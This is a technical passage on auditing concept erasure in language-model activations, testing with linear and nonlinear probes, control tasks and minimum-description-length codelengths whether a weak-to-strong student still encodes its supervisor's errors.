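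If the two classes have the same mean, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected log loss than a constant prediction. Log loss is convex in the probe's score, so replacing every item by its class mean never raises the expected loss. When the means are equal, this replacement makes all items identical, so the probe gives them all the same score. Conversely, if the means differ at all, some linear probe beats the constant.

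E needs more care than gender because a mistaken weak label is "no" in one true class and "yes" in the other. In a balanced sample, the student's mean representation can therefore be the same for mistakes and correct answers, even if the student encodes the weak label perfectly. An eraser fitted to E over the whole sample would then remove nothing, and the separate probes for each class would still recover E.

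The remedy is to remove one direction per true class. Let D be a matrix with two columns, each the average activation on the supervisor's mistakes minus the average on its correct answers, one for true "yes" items and one for true "no" items. With μ the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, the LEACE formula becomes

$$r(x)=x-D\,(D^{\top}\Sigma^{+}D)^{+}D^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(x-\mu)$$

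where the superscript + marks a (pseudo-)inverse. Applying r makes the two averages equal within each true class, and the student doesn't need to know the true answer for the eraser to work. This is the same formula as the earlier one with W and P, written out for two directions.

The guarantee limits a linear probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose an activation equals +1 on 90% of the supervisor's mistakes and −9 on the rest, and −1 on 90% of its correct answers and +9 on the rest. The activation averages 0 in both groups, so logistic regression learns to ignore it and scores 50%. But the linear rule "positive means mistake" is right 90% of the time. Real activations are rarely this lopsided, and a nonlinear probe would detect the difference. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes, though. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved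 boundary still separates the two groups after LEACE.

The guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. If a linear probe trained and scored on that data performs above chance, the eraser's code has a bug. This test doesn't show whether the erasure holds on other data.

Erasure can work poorly on new items. Suppose an eraser is fitted to 200 mistakes and 200 correct answers from a single true class, the activations are Gaussian with 100 equally scaled dimensions, and the best possible linear probe would score 74% before erasure. Sampling noise tilts the estimated direction away from the true one, so after the estimated direction is removed, the best linear probe would still score about 65% on new items. With 4,000 dimensions, the estimate would be mostly noise, and the best probe would still score almost 74%. Belrose and colleagues fitted their part-of-speech erasers on about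 four million tokens and used another four million for evaluation, and nobody is likely to have that many clean labels for E.

### The probe, step by step

The same procedure works after an adversary or a projection.

1. Freeze the student in the exact form that people will use, with its eraser in place.
2. Run every item through it and store the activations at each layer, both at the last token of the question, where the student forms its answer, and averaged over all the question's tokens. For 10,000 items and a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 5 gigabytes.
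3. Balance E within each true class, as for the comparison models, and train a new logistic regression for each class, layer and position, starting from new weights. Compute any rescaling of the inputs from the probe's training items alone.
4. Tune the strength of the regularisation, which keeps the probe's weights small, on the validation items. It matters a great deal when a few hundred training items have thousands of dimensions.
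5. Repeat with about ten seeds. A linear probe trained to convergence reaches the same loss from any starting weights, so each seed should also redraw which correctly labelled items enter the balanced sample.
6. Choose the best layer, position and settings on the validation items, and score that probe once on the test items.

The first step is strict because any later training can undo an erasure. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital records, against an adversary that predicted patients' recorded race from the last token's activations. With five balanced groups, chance was 20%. A new nonlinear probe scored 20.6% at training step 1,200, but 22.8% after 800 more steps of the same run, about the level without an adversary. Retraining only the output layer can also bring back much of a bias. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations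 of short biographies, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. It rose to 0.158 after they refitted the classifier on the erased representations.

Reporting the best probe suits the audit better than reporting the average, because the student can use information about E that is readable at only one layer, even if probes at every other layer perform at chance. Averages over seeds are still useful for choosing among settings, because a single lucky seed can make a poor setting look good.

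An erased representation may also need more training data than an untouched one. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that LEACE reliably makes features less salient and harder to learn. A probe that fails after erasure may therefore just need more items or longer training. The simplest check is to train it on a quarter, a half and all of the available items. If its accuracy is still climbing at the end, the audit has found a lower limit and not an answer. (How complex a probe to allow is a separate choice, and it raises problems of its own.)

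### Correcting for the search

Thirty-two layers and two positions give 64 candidate probes, and even if all of them are at chance, the best will look useful. On 400 balanced validation items, a probe at chance has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the highest of 64 independent scores would average about 56%. The real figure would be somewhat lower because scores from neighbouring layers are correlated. Choosing the probe on validation items and scoring it once on test items removes this bias from the main result.

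Many auditors will also want to publish a test score for every layer, since a curve over the layers shows where E survives. The highest score on that curve has the same problem. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 2,000 test items, it raises the threshold for beating chance from 52.2% to about 53.8%.

A permutation test is less crude. The auditor shuffles E within each true class, repeats the entire search, and records the best score, doing this a few hundred times. The real best score should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. The shuffled searches use the same activations as the real one, so they have the same correlations between layers. Linear probes take little enough compute to make this many searches practical.

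Both corrections protect against false alarms, which favours the eraser. Auditors usually have more reason to worry about clearing a student that still holds supervisor information, so it makes sense to publish the uncorrected curve as well, with the upper end of each confidence interval. If the best probe scores 51% with an interval that reaches 54%, the audit hasn't ruled out a score of 54%.

The intervals have to account for any grouping in the data. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* splits its data by patient and resamples whole patients to compute its intervals, since one patient can have several records. An audit of E would split its data by question template and resample whole templates.

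### Later layers and other tokens

Later layers can make a nonlinear trace of E easier to read, and they can also rebuild E from other tokens. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can copy E into the last token from earlier tokens that the eraser didn't touch. In the hospital study, a linear probe on the best checkpoint scored 20.3% on the last token, which the adversary had targeted, but 32.2% on the average over all tokens, so an auditor who looked only at the last token would have passed this model. The last token never held much to remove, since probes on it in the original model scored under 24%. When the researchers targeted the average with a stronger adversary, the best checkpoint was still at 30.8% on validation data.

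Erasing at every layer helps only if the erasers are fitted in order. An eraser at layer 5 changes the activations that reach layer 6, so an eraser fitted to layer 6 of the untouched model may fail on them. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the first layer's eraser, apply it, and fit the next layer's eraser to the activations that result. At some layers of some models, this made the activations grow until the model's output was no longer a number. They fixed this by blending LEACE with a simpler projection that can't enlarge the activations. Every blend of the two keeps the linear guarantee.

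With an eraser at every layer, the auditor should probe twice per layer, just before the eraser and just after it. A high score before the eraser and a score near chance after it mean that the previous layer rebuilt E and the eraser removed it. This helps, but the student may already have used E inside the layer that rebuilt it.

### Data unlike the fitting data

An eraser fitted on science questions makes the averages equal on those questions, but on history questions the supervisor may fail for different reasons, and its mistakes may shift the activations in another direction. To test this, the auditor keeps the eraser fixed, collects clean labels for a sample of history questions, and trains a new probe on that sample. Reusing the science probe wouldn't be enough, because a 50% score on history could mean either that the eraser worked there or that the probe had learned a pattern that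 exists only in science.

Barrett and colleagues ran the second kind of experiment, applying already trained attackers to new data to test whether the original finding was general. Poor transfer matters less for E than it did for gender, because a supervisor's mistakes can be specific to one kind of question, and a student that copies them only on those questions is still copying the supervisor. But if a probe fails even on new items of the same kind, it has probably learned a chance pattern in the sample, and the auditor shouldn't report that pattern as residual information.

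### Probes that succeed for the wrong reason

The opposite danger is that a probe scores well even though the student retains no information about its supervisor. Kumar and colleagues studied this for both families of erasure. For adversarial training, they proved in a simplified linear setting that for every encoder that has removed the concept, there can be another that keeps it, gives the adversary the same accuracy, and separates the task's classes by a wider margin. Under further conditions, the second encoder does better on the training objective, so a perfect optimiser would keep the concept.

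In their experiments, one task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never", which correlates with contradiction. After adversarial training, probe accuracy on negation remained above 50%, at about the rate at which the task label alone predicts negation. An encoder that had removed negation completely would give the same score, because its task features would still predict negation at that rate. But the classifier still relied on negation, though less than before. On two Twitter datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifier's reliance on the concept to be removed.

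For E, difficulty is the shortcut that remains after balancing, so the erased student may still hold supervisor information even if its probe only matches the clean-trained student's 65%. To look for that information, the auditor can borrow Kumar and colleagues' idea of scoring a classifier on the items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Here, those are the easy questions that the supervisor got wrong and the hard ones that it got right, with difficulty ranked by the clean-trained student's confidence in the true answer. A probe that uses only difficulty would score well below 50% on this subset, because it would predict that the supervisor succeeded on the easy questions and failed on the hard ones. A probe that still scores above 50% is using something else, most likely the supervisor's particular mistakes. The subset may be small, though, which would make the interval wide.

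Erasure can also damage the student, which a probe of E alone wouldn't reveal. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that, under the simplest kind of projection, a task direction with cosine ρ to the removed direction keeps √(1−ρ²) of its length, which is 80% at ρ = 0.6 and 44% at ρ = 0.9. A different linear map can preserve the task direction exactly, but it has to stretch some other direction by at least 1/√(1−ρ²), or 2.3 times at ρ = 0.9. LEACE doesn't guarantee that any particular task is preserved either. In a weak-to-strong student, the removed direction and the task direction probably overlap a lot. Among examples with the same true label, the direction that separates the supervisor's mistakes from its correct answers is the one that encodes its answer, which the student was trained to give.

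Kumar and colleagues propose checking that a removal method doesn't harm a model that never used the concept. Both kinds of erasure failed this check in their tests. Null-space projection reduced classifiers that had never used the concept to guessing, and when they continued training another such classifier with an adversary, it began to rely on the concept after about six epochs. In an audit of E, the clean-trained student is the natural model for this check. The auditor fits the same kind of eraser to it, using the same items, and measures its accuracy before and after erasure. In the invented example, accuracy starts at 90%. If it falls to 84%, the eraser is removing knowledge of the task, and a low probe score on the weak-to-strong student may mean only that the eraser has destroyed much of that student's representation.

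## Nonlinear probes and how much capacity to allow

### Four points that a linear probe can't separate

Supervisor error is the result of comparing two answers, and a linear probe can't make that comparison because it can only add up evidence. Suppose the student in the invented example represents the true answer along one direction (t is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no") and the supervisor's answer along another (w, with the same coding). The 10,000 items then fall on four points:

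| Items | t | w | E | max(0, t − w) | max(0, w − t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both t and w average 0 over the mistakes and 0 over the correctly labelled items, so logistic regression over the whole sample can only guess, and LEACE fitted to E removes nothing. (A linear rule chosen for accuracy could still reach 75% on a balanced sample, by predicting a mistake whenever t − w is above 1.)

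A network with two hidden units classifies every case correctly. The units subtract the two inputs in opposite orders and output zero if the result is negative, which gives the last two columns. Their sum is 2 on every mistake and 0 everywhere else, so the output layer can identify mistakes by checking whether the sum is above 1.

The separate linear probes for each true class also score 100% here. Because t is constant within a class, each probe needs only w, and the two probes put weights of opposite sign on it.

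Splitting the classes is not always enough. Suppose an eraser has equalised the averages within each class, but one direction still has the value +2 or −2, equally often, on the supervisor's mistakes and 0 on its correct answers. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, while a small network can measure the distance from zero and find every mistake. Real linear erasers also leave information that only nonlinear probes can detect. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) removed the directions in word vectors that covary most with gender. With two directions removed, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender with 30 removed.

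A probe with more capacity still needs the clean label. Suppose an eraser aimed at E over the whole sample removes t and keeps w, so the student retains only its supervisor's answers. The supervisor is wrong on 20% of its "yes" labels and 20% of its "no" labels, so no probe of any size can predict E from w alone. A single network that also receives the clean label can recover E perfectly in both classes.

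### A probe that simulates the supervisor

Extra capacity can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the supervisor errs on 35% of questions that contain a number or a negation but not both, and on 5% of all other questions. If the four combinations are equally common, its overall error rate is 20%. Any capable language model represents numbers and negations, so a nonlinear probe could combine the two and predict E with about 73% accuracy on the balanced sample, even from a model that had never trained on a weak label.

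The problem gets worse as the probe's capacity grows. Because the activations generally preserve the question's text, a large enough probe with enough data could reconstruct the question and run its own copy of the supervisor. It would then detect almost complete supervisor information in every model it was attached to. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue more generally in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

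They proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was labelling parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

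| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random task. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, didn't help. Small hidden layers, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and, for parts of speech, fewer training examples did help, but none of them worked over a broad range of settings.

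Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy. An audit that picks the layer with the highest raw accuracy on E could likewise pick one where the question's wording is easy to read.

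Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes them as the baseline for probe accuracy. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that, in English, French and Spanish, selectivity largely agreed with a rival criterion that compares a representation with a simpler version of itself.

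Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags, can be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This was the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't encode the random labels. Each word always gets the same random tag, so if the representation makes the word easy to read, the control score partly measures the representation and not the probe.

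Control tasks need adapting for E. A random label for each question would be useless, because the test questions are new and every probe would score 50% on them. The label has to depend on something that appears in both the training and test items, such as the question's main noun. This control measures how easily a probe memorises associations with wording, but not whether it has learned the supervisor's habits, such as the one with numbers and negations, because those habits aren't random.

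### A ladder of probes

The comparison models from earlier in the audit deal with those habits better. If a probe is relearning the supervisor from the questions, it should do so about equally well from the clean-trained student, whose activations also preserve the questions. The auditor can therefore use a ladder of probes of increasing capacity and run every rung on all the models. These invented accuracies extend the earlier ones, which came from a linear probe:

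| Probe | Pretrained | Clean-trained | Before erasure | Erased | Erased, control task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, one per class | 62% | 65% | 74% | 67% | 54% |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 62% | 66% | 75% | 71% | 57% |
| One hidden layer, 128 units | 63% | 67% | 76% | 73% | 66% |
| Five hidden layers, 128 units each | 63% | 67% | 75% | 72% | 70% |

The linear probe found that the erased student led the clean-trained one by only two points, but the networks found a lead of five or six. Before erasure, both one-layer networks had found the same nine-point lead as the linear probe. The eraser therefore removed only three of the nine points as measured by the network with 128 units, compared with seven as measured by the linear probe. If the clean-trained student's scores had risen as fast with probe capacity as the erased student's, the larger probes would only have been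 learning more about the questions.

The control column is a reason to trust the 10-unit network more than the deep one. Both show a five-point gap, but the 10-unit network has little ability to memorise wording.

Pimentel and colleagues, who would always use the best-performing probe, would object to any preference for the smaller network. They call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. An audit can accept part of this argument. A weak probe understates the residue, so the ladder should go up to the strongest probe that the data can support. But the raw score of that probe isn't the result. The result is how much better the probe does on the erased student than on the clean-trained one. (Codelength offers another answer to the capacity problem, by charging a probe for the labels it needs to learn from.)

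The amount of training data will usually limit a nonlinear probe before its capacity does. With 4,096 inputs, a network with 10 hidden units has about 41,000 weights and one with 128 units has over 524,000, but the invented audit has only 800 training items. A signal like the exclusive-or of t and w depends on the product of two coordinates, and 4,096 coordinates form about 8.4 million pairs. Unless the two directions stand out, for example by having much larger variance than the rest, a network may never find the right pair. The linear probes within each class have only 4,096 weights each, so they remain the better test for any trace they can detect.

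### What stronger probes find after nonlinear erasure

Several recent methods are designed to defeat nonlinear probes. All the evidence here comes from erasing attributes such as gender from the frozen activations of pretrained models, not from weak-to-strong students.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured what linear erasure leaves behind in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took 12,000 examples for each concept, fitted the erasers on 7,200 of them, and trained a new network with 128 hidden units on the erased activations. After LEACE, the network still identified the gender of the person described in a biography 74.3% of the time, averaged over the models, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. It identified unsafe responses 73.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for guessing.

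They then removed the two directions along which the spread of the activations differed most between the groups. This targets traces like the ±2 example, where the averages match but the spreads don't. Accuracy fell to 68.7% for gender and 62.5% for safety. To reduce what remained, their method trains a network to predict the concept and moves each activation vector a small step to weaken the prediction, using only directions in which similar, unedited activations vary. It repeats this for 60 rounds and trains a replacement for that network every eighth round. The full combination, MANCE++, lowered the new network's accuracy to 53.9% for gender and 51.2% for safety. The edit was supposed to preserve information about the person's profession, and the accuracy of a probe for it fell by 1.4 points.

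These figures may overstate how well the method works. The network that tested the result had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps, while the networks inside the eraser had 512 and trained for 800. For each setting, Avitan and colleagues also reported the round with the least leakage on the test data, among the rounds that didn't damage the other concept too much. In one model, Gemma 3 12B, the test network scored 53.9% on gender after LEACE alone, exactly the guessing rate, and 60.6% after the researchers removed two more directions. Removing directions can't add information, so the lower score almost certainly came from a network that failed to learn. Avitan and colleagues say that their measurements don't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

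Removing differences in spread could be disastrous for E. In the four-point example, t and w agree whenever the supervisor is right and disagree whenever it is wrong. The spread therefore differs along t + w and t − w, and removing both directions deletes the entire plane, including the true answer.

Erasure also does more damage when the target correlates closely with information that must survive. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 facial attributes from image embeddings and checked five other attributes for damage. MANCE++ could keep the average loss within one point for 39 of the 40 targets when those five were the least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. For a student trained on weak labels, the task and the supervisor's answers are likely to be closer to the highly correlated case.

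*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD. Like LEACE, it uses a projection, but it keeps a chosen number of dimensions and learns which ones make the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages, as similar as possible. It measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The basic method struggled with strong linear signals, so a cascaded version applies a linear eraser first. On BERT's representations of about 400,000 biographies, the cascaded version kept 150 of 768 dimensions. A newly trained network's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, against 53.5% for guessing, and accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With only 50 dimensions, accuracy on both fell to 54.1%.

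On tweets, the linear projection tested by Saillenfest and Lemberger kept 15 dimensions. Probes could still predict race with 57.2% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear methods did better on both, lowering race accuracy to 53.7% and keeping sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to a limit of linear projections, which may have to delete a large part of the representation to remove a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly. They also averaged their probe accuracies over five runs, but an auditor would want the highest of the five.

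In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) test their own method with more varied probes. They train an encoder to compress each activation vector into a 512-number code and a decoder to rebuild the vector from the code and the concept label. A penalty pushes the code towards statistical independence from the concept. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the independence exact, the code keeps everything except the concept, as long as the concept was already independent of everything else.

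Their main probe is a network with five hidden layers of 128 units. They train it three times from different starting points and report the highest accuracy. On BERT's biographies, gender came out at about 56%, against 53.7% for guessing, and profession at about 74%, down from 80.5%. They then tried three other kinds of probe: a slightly shallower network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each item by the labels of the most similar training items. The accuracy of each on the erased concept was:

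| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets labelled for mentions | Race, tweets labelled for sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

No probe was strongest everywhere. On the tweets labelled for mentions, the network scored 2.8 points above guessing and nearest neighbours scored 7.2 points above, so an auditor using only the network would have missed more than half of what was readable. Simai and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the probe family, which seems fair for the other two datasets but too strong for this one. They also trained each configuration from five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off, so a typical run would probably have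 a somewhat worse one.

The theorem doesn't protect a weak-to-strong student from the exclusive-or problem. In the four-point example, a code that keeps only t and a code that keeps only w are both independent of E, and in either case the decoder can recover the missing variable from the code and E. The training objective therefore doesn't distinguish between them. If the auditor then sets E to 0 for every item to produce an "error-free" student, the first code gives a student that always answers correctly, while the second gives one that always repeats the supervisor's answer. Applying the independence penalty separately within each true class rules out the second code, because w predicts E perfectly within each class.

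The table below shows roughly how much is lost when each method erases gender from biographies. The LEACE and MANCE++ figures are averages over 13 models and the other two are for BERT, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Eraser | Gender after erasure | Guessing | Change in profession accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | 74.3% | 53.9% | +0.2 points |
| MANCE++ | 53.9% | 53.9% | −1.4 points |
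| LEOPARD, cascaded, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 53.5% | −14.5 points |
| Simai and colleagues' encoder | about 56% | 53.7% | about −6 points |

The researchers measured these losses by training a new classifier on the erased activations. A student has to keep working with its existing later layers, which is harder. When Simai and colleagues put decoded activations back into a language model as it generated text, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. It rose about as much when they encoded and decoded activations without changing the concept. Their usable version adds the difference between two decoded vectors to the original activation. That suits steering, but the result isn't the erased code they had tested for leakage, so an auditor would have to probe the modified activations again.

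### Choosing probes and stating a negative result

The probes in an audit should be at least as strong as any adversary inside the eraser, and at least one should work on a different principle. Besides the linear probes for each class, a reasonable minimum is a network, a kernel machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. An ensemble of decision trees is also useful because it can detect thresholds in single coordinates. The auditor should train each network from several starting points and treat the restarts as part of the search on the validation items.

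The right probe capacity also depends on the layer. After a transformer's last layer, only a rescaling and a linear map produce the answer, so the student probably can't use a trace there that takes a five-layer network to read. In the middle of the model, many nonlinear layers remain, so a deep probe is a fair test of what they could extract.

Probes can also fail for trivial numerical reasons. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, an existing method that shifts and stretches activations to match a group's average and spread. New probes predicted toxicity from the modified activations with 71.3% accuracy. After the researchers mathematically undid the modification, probes reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched activations, so the first probes had missed much of the information. An auditor who knows the eraser's formula should undo any invertible part before probing. An auditor who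 doesn't should at least rescale the activations so that all directions have similar variance.

A positive control tests whether nonlinear probes can learn a nonlinear feature from the available data. The auditor picks two features that linear probes easily predict from the student, such as whether a question contains a number and whether it contains a negation, and trains every probe in the ladder to predict whether exactly one of them is present. If none of the networks learns this from 800 items, their failure to predict E is weak evidence of erasure.

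Shao and colleagues observe that current methods can only remove information with respect to a specific class of classifiers, so a report of a negative result has to name the class. For the invented audit, the report could read: "With 800 balanced training items, none of our linear, network, kernel or nearest-neighbour probes predicted supervisor error more than one point better from the erased student than from the clean-trained one. On 2,000 test items, the intervals reach as high as three points. The networks passed the positive control." Writing only "E is not recoverable" would claim much more than the probes can support.

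The statement should include the number of items because a small sample can miss a faint trace. Simai and colleagues also tested without a probe whether their code was independent of race, by comparing a measure of dependence with its values after each of 500 shuffles of the labels. On the tweets labelled for mentions, they repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size. It detected dependence in none of the samples of 1,000 items, 4 of the samples of 2,000 and 13 of the samples of 5,000.

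## Measuring residual information in bits

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how many labels or how large a network the probe needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed minimum description length (MDL) probing for studying linguistic properties. The method combines accuracy and the effort needed to reach it into one number, measured in bits.

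Two people, Alice and Bob, both have the student's activations and the clean label for every item in the balanced sample. Alice also knows E and wants to send it to Bob in as few bits as possible. The number of bits she needs is the codelength. If the activations contain no useful information about E, she needs at least one bit per item. If they do, she can send fewer.

### From log loss to codelength

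Suppose Alice and Bob already share a trained probe that gives a probability for each possible value of E. By a standard result in coding theory, they can build a code in which a value with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the probe gave 0.8 to the value that turns out to be true, that label costs 0.32 bits. At 0.5 it costs 1 bit, and at 0.01 it costs 6.6. Over n items the total is

$$L_p(e_{1:n}\mid z_{1:n},y_{1:n})=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(e_i\mid z_i,y_i)$$

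The codelength is the log loss that probe training already minimises, summed over the items instead of averaged. The baseline is the uniform code, which does not depend on the activations and uses log₂ K bits per label for K classes, or 1 bit for a yes/no variable. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the actual codelength.

The formula doesn't count the bits needed to send Bob the probe, which Alice trained on labels he doesn't have yet. A large network could memorise all 4,000 labels and bring the sum close to zero, but Alice would then have to send the network, which contains the labels. The online code and the variational code account for the probe in different ways.

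### The online code

In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree in advance on its architecture, training procedure and random seed, and on block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Both of them train the probe on those labels and get identical weights, θ₁.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the labels up to t₂.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

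The total is

$$L^{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{s-1}}(e_j\mid z_j,y_j)$$

Here θₛ₋₁ is the probe trained on the first tₛ₋₁ labels. Every label after the first block is therefore test data once and training data afterwards. Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the data and each later block at about twice the previous point, until they reach the whole dataset. With the 4,000 balanced items of the running example, the first block would hold four items, so the example uses boundaries at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. (It also assumes that the auditor fitted the eraser on other items. Under the split suggested earlier, fewer than 4,000 would be left.)

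The losses below are invented, independently of the accuracies in the earlier tables. In this example, the eraser has made E harder to learn but has not removed it.

| Items coded | Labels the probe trained on | Loss before erasure | Bits | Loss after erasure | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–500 | none | 1.00 | 500 | 1.00 | 500 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.90 | 450 | 1.00 | 500 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 | 0.85 | 850 | 0.98 | 980 |
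| 2,001–4,000 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1,600 | 0.80 | 1,600 |
| Total | | | 3,400 | | 3,580 |

The compression is 1.18 before erasure and 1.12 after it, although the final loss is the same. After a clean erasure, every block would cost about one bit per label, or about 4,000 bits in total. A probe that overfits can exceed that total. With losses of 1.40, 1.20 and 1.05, the total is 4,500 bits, because the probe often assigns high probability to the wrong label.

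If Bob had started with the final probe, encoding the labels would have taken about 4,000 × 0.80 = 3,200 bits in both cases. The remainder, 200 bits before erasure and 380 after, is the extra codelength needed because the probe had to learn the pattern. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines this remainder exactly as the codelength minus n times the final probe's loss on test data. It proves that the expected value is zero for random labels, so a clean erasure should give about zero. But a low value doesn't establish a clean erasure. If a single coordinate of the activations equalled E, the probe would find it almost immediately and the remainder would also be small.

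Voita and Titov interpret a similar remainder, computed with the loss of a probe trained on all the data, as the probe's description length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recently proved a version of this interpretation in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. Averaged over possible sets of labels, the remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training procedure tends to produce. The theorem requires the network to fit its training labels nearly perfectly, and the bound can fail for networks that underfit. In their tests on 99 image classifiers, three severely underfitted networks had a negative remainder, which can't be a description length. A regularised probe on a well-erased student should underfit, so the interpretation is a helpful intuition for the audit, but the theorem doesn't prove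 it there.

### The variational code

The variational code sends the probe explicitly. Writing out the weights would be hopeless: a linear probe on 4,096 activations, at 16 bits per weight, takes over 65,000 bits, and the labels themselves take only 4,000. But most weights don't need that precision. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and Alice trains a distribution β that says how exactly each weight has to be set. The codelength is

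$$L^{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(e_i\mid z_i,y_i)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β has moved from the prior. A weight that can stay as vague as the prior costs nothing, and a weight that must take a precise value is expensive. The second term is the usual log loss, averaged over probes drawn from β. Alice chooses β to minimise the sum, which is the negative of the standard objective in variational inference.

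The online code is short when a small sample is enough to reveal the pattern, and the variational code is short when a few imprecise weights can express it. Voita and Titov argue that both code lengths reflect the strength of the regularity in the data. The online code needs only an ordinary probe trained several times. The variational code needs a Bayesian probe and a different loss, but if the prior favours sparse networks, it also prunes the probe, so the auditor can see how large a network the task needed.

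### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on the control task of Hewitt and Liang, in which each word gets a random part-of-speech tag that a probe can only memorise. They used about 950,000 labelled words, ELMo activations and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a size that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective.

| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
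| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (word embeddings) | real | 93.7% | 173 kbits | 163 kbits |
| 0 (word embeddings) | random | 96.3% | 302 kbits | 267 kbits |
| 1 | real | 97.5% | 96 kbits | 85 kbits |
| 1 | random | 91.9% | 515 kbits | 470 kbits |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differed by 5.6 points, but the online code for the random tags was more than five times as long. At layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but the code for them was still much longer. The layer 1 probes started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers. Pruning left 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

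Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy at layer 0 led to the wrong conclusion in eight, while codelength never did. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also reversed between two random seeds (97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% and 97.48% with the other), but their codelengths remained clearly different.

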